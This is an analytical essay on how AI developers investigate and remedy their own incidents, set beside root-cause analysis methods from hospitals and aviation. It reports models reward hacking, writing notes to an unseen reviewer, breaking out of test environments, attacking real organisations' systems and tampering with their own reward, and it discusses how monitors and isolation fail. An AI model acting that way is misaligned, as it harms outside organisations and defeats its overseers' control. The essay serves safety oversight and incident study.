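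The Decoder also doubts xAI's explanation. Musk has repeatedly promoted the claim about South Africa, and the site asks whether xAI is deliberately steering Grok towards his politics. xAI's statement contradicts this, but the company did not publish evidence that would settle the matter. The answer affects the remedy, because a review rule that restrains ordinary employees would do little about an instruction from someone with authority over the reviewers.

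Publishing the prompts lets outsiders notice a strange instruction, but a company can also change a chatbot's answers by retraining it. In tests in April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about controls other than the prompt.

An earlier case involved the release of a whole model. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, reports that Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on users of its search engine, Bing, in India in 2022, before OpenAI had announced the model. The two companies had set up a joint safety board to review AI systems before release, but Microsoft reportedly ran the test without the board's clearance and against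 OpenAI's advice. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly did not share this information, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

This account comes from journalists, not from a developer examining its own error, so it has no official explanation to compare with a remedy. It matters a great deal whether the people at Microsoft thought that a limited test did not count as a release, or knew that it did and chose not to comply. In either case, Microsoft could proceed without the approval of the companies' board because it already had the model and a product to run it in. Better advice from the board would not have helped. The fitting remedy is to withhold the working model until the board has approved its use.

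### Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic has disclosed errors at an earlier stage, in what it allowed into training. Its models learn partly by practising in reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring is flawed, a model can get a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, and training then reinforces the cheating. Developers therefore make many small sign-off decisions, one for each environment they allow into a training run.

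Automated monitors review Anthropic's environments before and during training, and a person decides what to do about each problem they flag. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing environments faster than this system could vet them. In April, it froze all changes to the environments in production for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of these environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated the flagged ones only after they were repaired.

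Anthropic also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Reviewers may have judged individual warnings poorly, or they may have received too many flags, most of them wrong.

The difference depends largely on how precise the monitor is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and two monitors each catch 90 of them. The invented figures below compare a monitor that rarely flags sound environments with one that often does.

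| | Precise alarm | Imprecise alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed environments flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Sound environments flagged | 18 | 270 |
| Total flags | 108 | 360 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 83% | 25% |
| Review time at 20 minutes per flag | 36 hours | 120 hours |

With the precise alarm, a reviewer needs a good reason to dismiss a flag, because the flag is probably correct. With the imprecise alarm, she could dismiss every flag unread and be right three times out of four, so she would learn to expect false alarms. If she still had only 36 hours, she could spend six minutes on each flag, and even a careful reviewer would let some flawed environments through.

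To find out which explanation fits, Anthropic could give a sample of the wrongly dismissed flags to other reviewers, allowing them plenty of time and not telling them that the dismissals were wrong. If these reviewers also dismissed the flags, the criteria or the alarms would be at fault. If they upheld the flags, Anthropic could check whether the original dismissals came from one or two people or became more common when the queue was long. The company's post gives no such figures, but its description of a system under strain favours the systemic explanation. Its staff were also not generally careless about odd signs. In February, they noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, so they discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

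A different monitoring system at Anthropic can lose correct flags without anyone being careless. It monitors how the company's staff use its models, and software discards likely false alarms before researchers review about 50 cases a week. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that this filtering reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems.

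Anthropic's remedies for the dismissed flags reflect both explanations. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which addresses the reviewers' judgement, and it expects to work with the people who build environments to make the monitors more precise. Stricter criteria alone would slow each review and lengthen the queue. The freeze temporarily relieved the pressure of volume, and repaired environments now need a new certification before they can return to training. But Anthropic did not say it would limit new environments to the number its reviewers can handle, which would be the most direct response to producing them too quickly.

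### Training on the model's reasoning by accident

While looking into its environments, Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The company tries hard to avoid this, because rewarding or penalising the reasoning could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

Nobody appears to have approved this knowingly. Anthropic traced it to several misconfigurations, and found other problems caused by messy code that had accumulated over time. It rebuilt the system so that rewards and environments must follow a common specification, and added technical protections against the leak. These protections fit the explanation well because they do not depend on an engineer remembering a rule. However, the explanation covers only the code, and leaves out people's decision, perhaps for good reasons, to keep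 adding environments before tidying the system that ran them.

Errors in approving training can also weaken later safety evaluations. Evaluators read a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and many monitors depend on that reasoning too. If training has taught the model to hide those signs, even a careful evaluator may approve the model based on misleading evidence.

Anthropic tested how much harm flawed training environments could do by training a model on 80 real environments where earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to much worse behaviour. Because the researchers deliberately concentrated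 the flaws, however, it doesn't measure how much damage the few environments behind the dismissed flags did. Anthropic suspects that imperfections in its quality control may have contributed to the testing incidents of 2026.

### A risk rating with a gap in its evidence

In February 2026, Anthropic published its first Risk Report and rated the risk from its models as very low. In August, it raised that rating to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains what the first report missed.

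Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of these vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

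The immediate cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off logging as well as blocking, so no record of suspicious conversations reached a reviewer. Anthropic also explained that the February report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report. They could hardly have found this gap by reading the February report more carefully, since it did not mention the platforms. They might have found it by asking for a list of every way people reach the models, with proof that the filters worked on each. It is harder to say how far they were at fault for not asking, because the filters had been in place for nine months and the cause of the gap also kept the system designed to reveal such problems from revealing it.

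Anthropic used a model to search the old conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Staff set aside those from Anthropic's own teams and from deliberate attempts to test the filters, which left 62. They read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations, possibly including some from the tests, could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. It also says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps of this kind exist.

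That conclusion is frank, but changing an old rating does not prevent the same error from happening again. Given the explanation, regular tests of the filters on every platform would probably help, as would an alarm that sounds when a platform stops producing logs.

The August report itself had weaknesses that Anthropic knew about before publication. The company had asked a copy of Claude Mythos 5, with access to internal documents, to review the draft. The model wrote that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported, and it criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that some would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. The deadline came from Anthropic's own policy, which requires a report every three to six months.

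### Anthropic's compliance with its own policy

The October 2024 review that found late evaluations and missing techniques at Anthropic also found that the company had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one area to establish the required sixfold scaling buffer, a safety margin to allow for models growing between tests. ConductAtlas, which records the terms of companies' policies, reproduces Anthropic's admission of this. Anthropic thought the lapses posed little risk and used them as a basis for revising the policy.

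Changing a badly written rule can be the right remedy, but it is also the easiest one for a company that writes, interprets and enforces its own rules. thezvi expects developers to move a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks moving a threshold should require much stronger reasons than it does now, especially when a decision is pending, because people rushing towards a release will find rationalisations.

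A later revision to Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons gives some support to this worry. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, according to The Next Web. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report concluded that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new definition changes which decisions count as non-compliance, though it may well describe the danger better.

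Anthropic has strengthened its procedure for reporting non-compliance since 2024. At first, according to *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff could report concerns anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026, they can also take concerns to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If a concern is about the officer's own conduct, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, take proportionate corrective action, keep a record and protect whoever raised the concern from retaliation.

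The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those that the investigation did not substantiate, which gives directors a chance to see a pattern across minor cases that would look unimportant one at a time. The board should also hear promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Telling the public is optional, so outsiders may never learn of a pattern that directors see.

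About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover the quality of the decisions. For example, the reviewers could confirm that the right people had approved the February Risk Report, but they would not be asked to judge whether those people had rated the risk correctly.

Even procedural compliance can be hard to judge. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* alleges that the company broke its policy in 2026 by giving launch partners access to Claude Mythos Preview weeks before it published the required analysis of the model's risks. Anthropic treated the requirement as applying by the time it publicly announced the model and gave access to about 40 more organisations. The policy did not define a public release, and the post argues that no principled definition would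 include those organisations but exclude the launch partners. If giving the launch partners access counts as a public release, Anthropic published the analysis weeks late. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for both interpreting the policy and carrying it out.

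## How do high-hazard industries find the causes of an error?

The AI developers mostly investigated their own errors and chose how to explain them. Aviation, medicine, nuclear power and the chemical industry have established procedures for investigating errors, usually called root-cause analysis. In this structured process, investigators work back from an event to the conditions that, if changed, would prevent a repeat. They usually find several such conditions rather than a single root cause.

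### The steps of an investigation

In an invented hospital case, a nurse sets an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, to 50 millilitres an hour instead of 5. A colleague checks the setting and misses the error. The patient receives ten times the intended dose and survives.

The investigators begin by preserving evidence. They take the pump out of use before anyone resets it, copy its log, keep the drug bag with its label, and interview both nurses while their memories are fresh. Evidence can vanish faster in software, where a company may delete a virtual machine as soon as its job ends. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, therefore treats collecting and keeping evidence as part of the response, alongside shutting the activity down. Its ten practices are voluntary and meant for organisations that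 train or test AI agents. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt" showing which version ran, with what configuration, who approved it and what changed. An evaluator who discovers a fault three months later could then tell each client whether its runs were affected.

Investigators then build a timeline of what happened and what each person knew at each point. They need both because a decision that looks absurd afterwards may have been reasonable given what the person knew. At OpenAI, for example, the people who restarted the cyber evaluations in July did not know what their colleagues had seen in May.

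The investigators pick out the causal factors from the timeline, including any that only made the harm worse. The causal factors here include the mistyped rate, the missed check, and the pump's acceptance of a dangerous rate. If the nurse had also arrived late that morning, they would leave that out unless it had affected what she did at the pump.

They then ask what made each factor likely. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *RCA2*, a guide for hospitals, includes five "rules of causation." Two of them require investigators to find a preceding cause for every human error and every breach of procedure. A failure to act counts as a cause only if the person had a duty to act. Under these rules, the analysis can't end with "the nurse was careless." An acceptable finding would be that the pump shows 5.0 and 50 in the same small type, which makes a tenfold error easier to enter and harder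 to see.

Investigators could keep asking questions indefinitely, from the pump's display to the hospital's purchasing rules, its budget and national health spending. In practice, they stop when they reach a condition that the hospital, or someone it can influence, can change. They may also have to stop because they have no more evidence. A good report makes clear why they stopped, because readers might otherwise mistake the last thing anyone was willing to say for the root cause.

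The investigators then choose corrective actions. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement tells them to find at least one reasonably strong action for each cause and to present all the actions to a senior leader for approval.

Finally, somebody has to check that the actions worked. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires at least one measure for each action. A process measure confirms that staff carried out the action, and for the pump it might be the share of pumps with a new dose limit. An outcome measure shows whether the action had the intended effect, and here it might be the number of tenfold overdoses that still reach patients. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from an American society for hospital risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the final analysis meeting and audits to confirm that staff keep following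 the changes for 12 to 18 months. People tend to follow a new rule while they remember the event behind it, so a check after a month would be weak evidence that the change will last.

### How the main methods differ

The steps leave open how to look for causes, and the choice of method affects what an investigator finds.

Five whys, which Toyota made famous, is the simplest method. The investigator asks why the event happened, then asks why about each answer, for about five rounds. Why did the patient get too much of the drug? The pump was set to 50. Why was it set to 50? The nurse mistyped the rate. Why did nobody notice? The second nurse was interrupted. The method is quick, needs no training, and pushes people past their first answer. But each question has several true answers, and the investigator follows only one. An investigator who answered the second question with "the pump accepts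 any rate" would trace the error to the pump's manufacturer instead of the ward.

In barrier analysis, the investigator identifies the hazard and the person or thing it could harm, then lists everything that should have kept them apart. For each barrier, the investigator asks whether it existed, whether people used it and whether it held. In the hospital, the second nurse's check failed, and the pump had no limit on its rate. The list makes missing safeguards easy to see, which five whys often doesn't, but it doesn't explain why they were missing.

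A fault tree, which engineers at Bell Laboratories devised in the early 1960s for work on the Minuteman missile, puts the bad outcome at the top and branches down through every combination of causes that could produce it. The engineer joins causes with "and" where all of them are necessary and with "or" where one is enough. The tree also allows calculation. Suppose that in 100,000 infusions, nurses mistype 100 rates and the second nurse misses 20 of those errors. Suppose too that the pharmacy prints 10 labels with a rate ten times too high. The second nurse compares the pump with the label, so she cannot catch these. The chance of an overdose is then

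(0.001 × 0.2) + 0.0001 = 0.0003,

or 30 overdoses in 100,000 infusions. A perfect second check would still leave 10. A pump that blocked 95% of tenfold errors from either source would leave one or two, even if the second nurse became no more careful. The true figure would be higher if one emergency distracted both nurses, a common-cause failure. A fault tree also covers only the causes that somebody thought to draw.

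The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS, came out of American naval aviation and builds on Reason's layers. It sorts the contributors to an accident into four levels:

- **Unsafe acts** are the errors and violations of the people closest to the event, such as the mistyped rate.
- **Preconditions for unsafe acts** include fatigue, poor communication and badly designed equipment.
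- **Unsafe supervision** covers managers who plan work badly or leave a known problem alone, for example by scheduling a nurse for a double shift.
- **Organisational influences** are decisions about money, staffing, policy and culture, such as a hiring freeze.

Because every investigator uses the same categories, an organisation can count them across many cases and find, for example, that interruptions contributed to half of its drug errors. The categories also remind investigators to look for causes higher in the organisation than the ward. But a category such as "inadequate supervision" names a problem without explaining it, and the four levels fit a single organisation better than a customer and a supplier who share the work.

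Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) from the view that safety depends on controllers enforcing constraints. A controller is any person, organisation or computer program that directs a process and receives feedback about it. A constraint is a condition that must always hold, such as "the pump must not exceed the safe rate for this drug". The investigator draws the whole control structure, with instructions running down and feedback running up. For each controller, the investigator asks which constraint it should have enforced, what it did instead, and why that made sense given its goals, information and model of the process. Finally, the investigator looks for problems across the structure, such as conflicting goals or lost messages.

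CAST can explain an accident in which nothing broke. Suppose the pharmacy had set a maximum rate in the pump's software, and ward staff had switched it off because it kept blocking legitimate doses. The pharmacists believed the limit protected patients, while the nurses found it a nuisance and thought the second check was enough. Barrier analysis would identify the disabled barrier, but CAST would also show that the pharmacy had no way of hearing that its limit was too strict. CAST requires time and access to the people involved, because nobody can establish why an action made sense to someone without talking to that person. An outsider who guesses may end up inventing excuses.

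### Keeping the investigation apart from blame

All of these methods depend on people describing their own mistakes, so aviation investigates causes separately from fault. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for investigating aircraft accidents, makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and rules out assigning blame or liability. It also restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings, unless the responsible authority decides that disclosure matters more than the damage it may do to future investigations.

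In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot fine an airline. Federal law bars the board's report as evidence in civil suits for damages. In practice, the ban covers the board's analysis and its finding of probable cause, but courts can admit individual investigators' factual reports. The law has no provision on criminal trials, and a claimant's own experts can examine the wreckage and reach the same conclusion as the board.

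Without these limits, a mechanic who expected his words to decide a lawsuit would have good reason to say little, and an airline that expected the board's conclusion to cost it hundreds of millions of dollars would have good reason to fight over every sentence. The board can also recommend changes to things that were nobody's fault, which a court deciding whether a defendant was negligent has no reason to consider. Aviation still holds people accountable, since regulators can withdraw a pilot's licence and prosecutors can bring charges. They have to do so through their own proceedings, which duplicates work and makes bereaved families wait longer.

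Software companies that run large online services have a less formal version, the blameless post-mortem. After an outage, the team involved writes down the impact, the timeline, the contributing causes and a list of repairs, each assigned to someone. The team assumes that everyone acted reasonably on what they knew and avoids judging people, but it still has to be specific. In a useful post-mortem, the team would record that an engineer typed a command into the wrong window, and that the windows for the test and live systems looked identical.

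Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) invokes this practice. The company wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. That is a sensible way to find fixes it can make itself, and generous to Irregular. But Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies without explaining what each had understood, which is the kind of detail a blameless post-mortem is meant to bring out. Companies may be reluctant to publish such details because their post-mortems lack the legal protection that the NTSB's conclusions have.

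### Which corrective actions are strong?

American hospitals rank a corrective action higher the less it relies on people's memory and attention. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Action hierarchy tool* traces the categories in this ranking to the National Center for Patient Safety at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. RCA2 adopted them, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool* gives staff examples to follow.

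| Strength | Typical actions | For the infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Redesigned equipment, forcing functions, simpler processes | The pump refuses any rate above the drug's maximum |
| Intermediate | Checklists, software improvements, more staff or less work | The screen shows decimals in larger type |
| Weaker | Double checks, warnings, new policies, training | A second nurse confirms the rate |

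A forcing function makes the wrong action impossible, or blocks the next step until someone has done the right thing. For example, a microwave oven won't start with its door open. A forcing function works as well on a tired person as on an alert one. Training is less reliable when people are tired, and its effect fades as people forget it or leave.

Double checks, such as a second signature, are in the bottom group, the weaker actions. Both people can make the same mistake, and each may rely on the other to catch it. The Joint Commission accepts that weaker actions are often necessary to set expectations, but considers them unlikely to be enough alone.

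Organisations choose weak actions partly because they are cheap and quick. Reason (1997) suggested that organisations also choose them to reduce anxiety. Familiar reactions such as "write another procedure" and "blame and train" may do little to prevent the next accident, but they let people see that something is being done.

The ranking rates types of action, so a strong action will achieve nothing if it's aimed at the wrong cause. It also comes from hospitals, where a connector that fits only the oxygen outlet will stay safe for decades because the equipment doesn't look for ways around it. An AI agent, however, can spend many hours probing the software that confines it, and at OpenAI agents found a way out through a service that staff had considered secure. Engineers who apply the ranking to AI evaluations therefore need to keep testing even their strongest barriers.

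### Five whys applied to the Irregular misconfiguration

The public record of the Irregular case is large enough to show how these methods work and where an outsider has to stop. The company's own report offers one place to begin. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* concentrates on the exercise in which the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. Starting there, the chain is short:

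1. **Why did a model break into a real company's systems?** It treated the company as the fictional target.
2. **Why?** The two had the same name.
3. **Why did Irregular choose that name?** Its engineers believed that it belonged to no real company or website.
4. **Why did they believe that?** According to Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, which interviewed Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo, the company normally runs background checks on fictional names, but the domain was not widely known and staff missed the connection. Irregular calls this "human oversight".
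5. **Why did the check miss a registered domain?** The public record ends here. Irregular has not described what the check consisted of, and looking up a domain name usually takes seconds.

As a remedy, Irregular plans more systematic name checks that allow for new domains appearing over time. But this chain explains only some of the harm, because two of Anthropic's other incidents didn't depend on a shared name. In one, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. In the other, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one.

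Irregular maintains that the cases its customers disclosed come from one underlying issue. Calcalist reports that the issue arose in a single scenario, in which a malicious employee seeks access to a company's database, but Anthropic says that each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether other clients were affected. A critic quoted by The Record objects that incidents with a shared root cause are still separate incidents, and accuses Irregular of using wordplay to obscure the deeper issue. The objection is fair, because a shared name cannot have caused the incidents that didn't involve one.

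Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, so a second causal chain starts from the open connection.

| Question | Published answer | Where the record ends |
|---|---|---|
| Why could the models attack real systems? | The test environment was connected to the internet | The technical setting at fault is not public |
| Why was it connected? | Staff had not set up the isolation guards as intended | Irregular has not said who was to set them up |
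| Why not? | A misunderstanding, an error and time pressure | Neither company has said who misunderstood what, or what the deadline was |
| Why did the runs start anyway? | Nobody validated every route to the internet beforehand | Neither company has said whose job that was |
| Why did nobody have to prove isolation first? | Anthropic relied largely on the configuration itself | Anthropic has not explained why it considered this enough |

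The answers in this table come from Anthropic and from Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, as reported by Bloomberg. Calcalist reports that Irregular sometimes enables internet access deliberately to make tests realistic, and that "that same access" created the vulnerability. Read literally, this would mean that the connection was intentional, which would contradict the second row. OpenAI (2026) describes the environment as mistakenly connected, as Anthropic and Lahav do.

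Most of these statements would be consistent with a misunderstanding between the companies. Irregular may have left access on because it thought the tests called for it, while the developers thought they had ordered closed tests and wrote their prompts accordingly. No one has published evidence for this, but it would change the remedy. If an engineer mistyped a setting, the remedy is software that catches the slip. If two companies disagreed about what the test was supposed to be, they would first need a written specification, because the software would otherwise confirm the wrong setting.

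### The same case as a control problem

A CAST analysis would begin with the control structure. In the sketch below, the developer is Anthropic, and a question mark shows a link that the public record does not describe.

```
ANTHROPIC'S LEADERS
   | priorities, security rules      ^ evaluation results
   v                                 | warnings (?)
ANTHROPIC'S EVALUATION STAFF
   | model, prompt, deadline (?)     ^ results, transcripts
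   v                                 | proof of isolation (?)
IRREGULAR'S MANAGERS
   | staffing, procedures (?)        ^ reports on set-up (?)
   v                                 |
IRREGULAR'S ENGINEERS
   | fictional target, settings      ^ network logs (?)
   v                                 |
MODEL IN THE TEST ENVIRONMENT
   |
   |  connection that should not have existed
   v
COMPUTERS OF OUTSIDE ORGANISATIONS
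```

Most of the question marks are on the right, where feedback should travel up. Investigators who use a five-whys chain tend to miss problems with feedback, because they ask why people acted as they did and not what nobody told them. The next step is to examine each controller in turn. The inferences in the third column come from the published accounts, and interviews might overturn them.

| Controller | Constraint it failed to enforce | Why its conduct may have made sense | Where the record ends |
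|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Attack only systems inside the exercise | The prompt denied that there was internet access and set no scope, and the model read the evidence selectively | How well its written reasoning reflects what drove its actions |
| Irregular's engineers | Keep the environment closed | They were short of time and thought the set-up was right | What instructions they had, and from whom |
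| Irregular's managers | Start no run without proof of isolation | Earlier runs had apparently raised no alarm | Whether a second person was supposed to check |
| Anthropic's evaluation staff | Put no model with reduced safeguards in an unproven environment | A range with only fictional targets can look low-risk | Whether they asked for proof, and whether anyone read the network logs |
| Anthropic's leaders | Hold partners to the company's own security standard | Their spring security drive focused on protecting Anthropic's own systems | Whether anyone had warned them about partners' tests |

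The entry for the model shows an advantage of Leveson's CAST method for AI incidents. CAST can treat a program as a controller with an inaccurate picture of its surroundings, so an investigator can ask how much of that picture came from the prompt and how much from training.

The diagram can also show what caused the time pressure on Irregular's managers. Calcalist reports that Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's deployment, often within 48 to 72 hours. If the tests in question had such a deadline, the explanation should include whoever set it. Irregular may have set it by promising speed to win business, or a developer may have set it because it was in a hurry to release. If the developer set it, one cause of the engineer's misconfiguration would be another company's release schedule.

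Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic about several of the gaps in the last column. He asked whether anyone at either company had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before Anthropic began its review on 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. Anthropic's earlier reply had not answered his question about anomalous activity. He also asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned that such an incident could happen.

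The question about logs matters most for judging Irregular's defence. The company says that models left the exercise in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that this was hard to spot amid the suspicious activity of any hacking test. That is a good explanation of why a person reading transcripts would miss it, but a poor one of why nobody noticed the traffic, because any successful outside connection from a sealed environment is abnormal, however innocent it looks. The defence is much stronger if Irregular expected the environment to be online, which is another reason to find out what the two companies had agreed.

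### How strong are the published remedies?

The table applies the hospital ranking to the remedies that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced. It includes OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face break-in, which had a different cause but raised similar containment problems. The categories were not made for software, so another assessor might rank some entries a level higher or lower.

| Remedy | Strength | Reason |
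|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: more robust isolation for its high-risk internal cyber tests | Stronger | Works without anyone remembering a rule |
| Anthropic: live monitor that blocks an attempted escape and ends the task | Stronger, if reliable | Acts before a person has to, but can miss a new kind of attempt |
| OpenAI: stricter isolation, and automatic termination if nobody responds | Stronger | Removes a human decision, though termination was still only a plan in August |
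| OpenAI: monitors that page staff about severe behaviour | Intermediate | Improves detection but leaves the judgement to a person |
| Anthropic: partners agree to close, verify and test the environment | Weaker to intermediate | A policy that partners must remember to follow, stronger where they keep a checklist and record the results |
| Anthropic: prompts that state the scope as an instruction | Weaker | Works like a warning label and relies on the model to comply |
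| OpenAI: escalation triggers and clearer authority to stop a run | Weaker | A new procedure, although responders need one |
| OpenAI: review of third-party testing and meetings with other organisations | Weaker | A plan to develop rules |

OpenAI's response to the Irregular case is hard to rate because its August statement mostly lists subjects for the review, such as how to identify higher-risk evaluations, how to assess requests for internet access, and when to stop a run. These are sensible, and some could lead to strong controls, but OpenAI described no new barrier that would prevent a repeat at Irregular.

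Anthropic did more, but its strongest measures protect its own environments, and these incidents happened in someone else's. It has asked partners to commit to equivalent practices, but a partner working to a 48-hour deadline could skip the verification, just as someone apparently failed to set up the isolation guards the first time.

Anthropic could turn its request into a forcing function, because partners reach its models through a connection it controls. Before each evaluation, a small program inside the partner's environment could try to contact an outside address. Anthropic's system would not serve a model with reduced safeguards until the program reported that every attempt had failed. A dishonest partner could still fake the report, and a model might find a route the program had not tried. But the measure would catch a connection that someone had left open by mistake, even if everyone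 was in a hurry. Tests that need the internet would require a separate approval, so the two companies would have to agree beforehand which kind of test they were running.

Neither company has published an outcome measure for its partners' environments, such as the number of unintended connections that checks find each quarter. Anthropic's replay of the July incidents is useful evidence that its new live monitors can work, but it used cases the company already knew about. By ASHRM's standard for hospitals, Anthropic could not confirm until at least August 2027 that its partners have kept to the practices it announced in August 2026.

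## How far can a root-cause analysis be trusted?

Investigators usually start work after something has gone wrong, so they know an outcome that the people whose decisions they examine did not know at the time. This knowledge can lead investigators to overestimate how predictable the event was, and so to think that an engineer should have seen the danger coming. This is called hindsight bias. It can also lead to outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person could have known at the time, such as thinking less of the engineer's decision because somebody got hurt.

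### How knowing the outcome changes a judgement

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, first published in 1975) describes the experiments that established hindsight bias. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only this account. Four other groups each also read a sentence saying which outcome had happened, and for three of those groups the sentence was false.

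In one version of the experiment, students who did not know the result gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those who believed the British had won gave them 57%. Believing the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for that outcome from 21% to 38%. Across all the events, believing in an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

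The students also weighed the evidence differently depending on which side they believed had won. One detail in the account was that British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. On a seven-point scale, students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Knowing the outcome may likewise affect which facts an investigator picks out of a file.

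As Fischhoff accepts, a higher estimate is not necessarily a mistake, because the result of a war is evidence about the strength of the two armies. He also asked other students to guess the answers of people who had not known the outcome. Students who knew the outcome gave guesses that were on average 8.7 points higher than those of students who did not. This error is harder to excuse. Their task was close to that of an investigator working out what an engineer could have foreseen.

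Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil for their preprint *Hindsight Bias*. They found no significant difference in their main comparison, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled the data. The size of the effect in short written exercises is therefore uncertain. Experiments with professionals who judge work in their own field are more relevant to investigations.

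Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient was injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and each reviewer saw one version. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary. The effect appeared in 15 of the 21 pairs. The reviewers used their own sense of reasonable practice rather than a written standard, which probably left more room for the outcome to influence them.

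In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit* (2024), Plaum, Visser and colleagues ran a similar test with 191 Dutch doctors and added versions that did not mention an outcome. The table gives the percentage of doctors who rated the care adequate.

| Case, with the quality of care the researchers intended | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
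| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury (below-average care) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In a fourth case, where the care was excellent, the outcome made no significant difference. A bad outcome roughly halved approval of good care in the abdominal pain case, and a good outcome tripled approval of poor care in the chest pain case. An organisation that investigates only harmful events may therefore judge those events too harshly and miss careless work that happened to turn out well. In AI testing, an engineer who leaves a network route open has made the same error whether or not a model finds the route.

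Thinking harder about a case does not seem to reduce outcome bias much. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors marked trainee doctors who had all failed to consider a second possible diagnosis. The trainees scored an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The pass mark is 6, so the outcome moved the average from a pass to a fail. About 97% of the supervisors' written comments concerned the trainee's reasoning rather than the result, so the comments would have given little sign of the bias. The supervisors scored the trainees again after writing the comments, and the scores did not change significantly.

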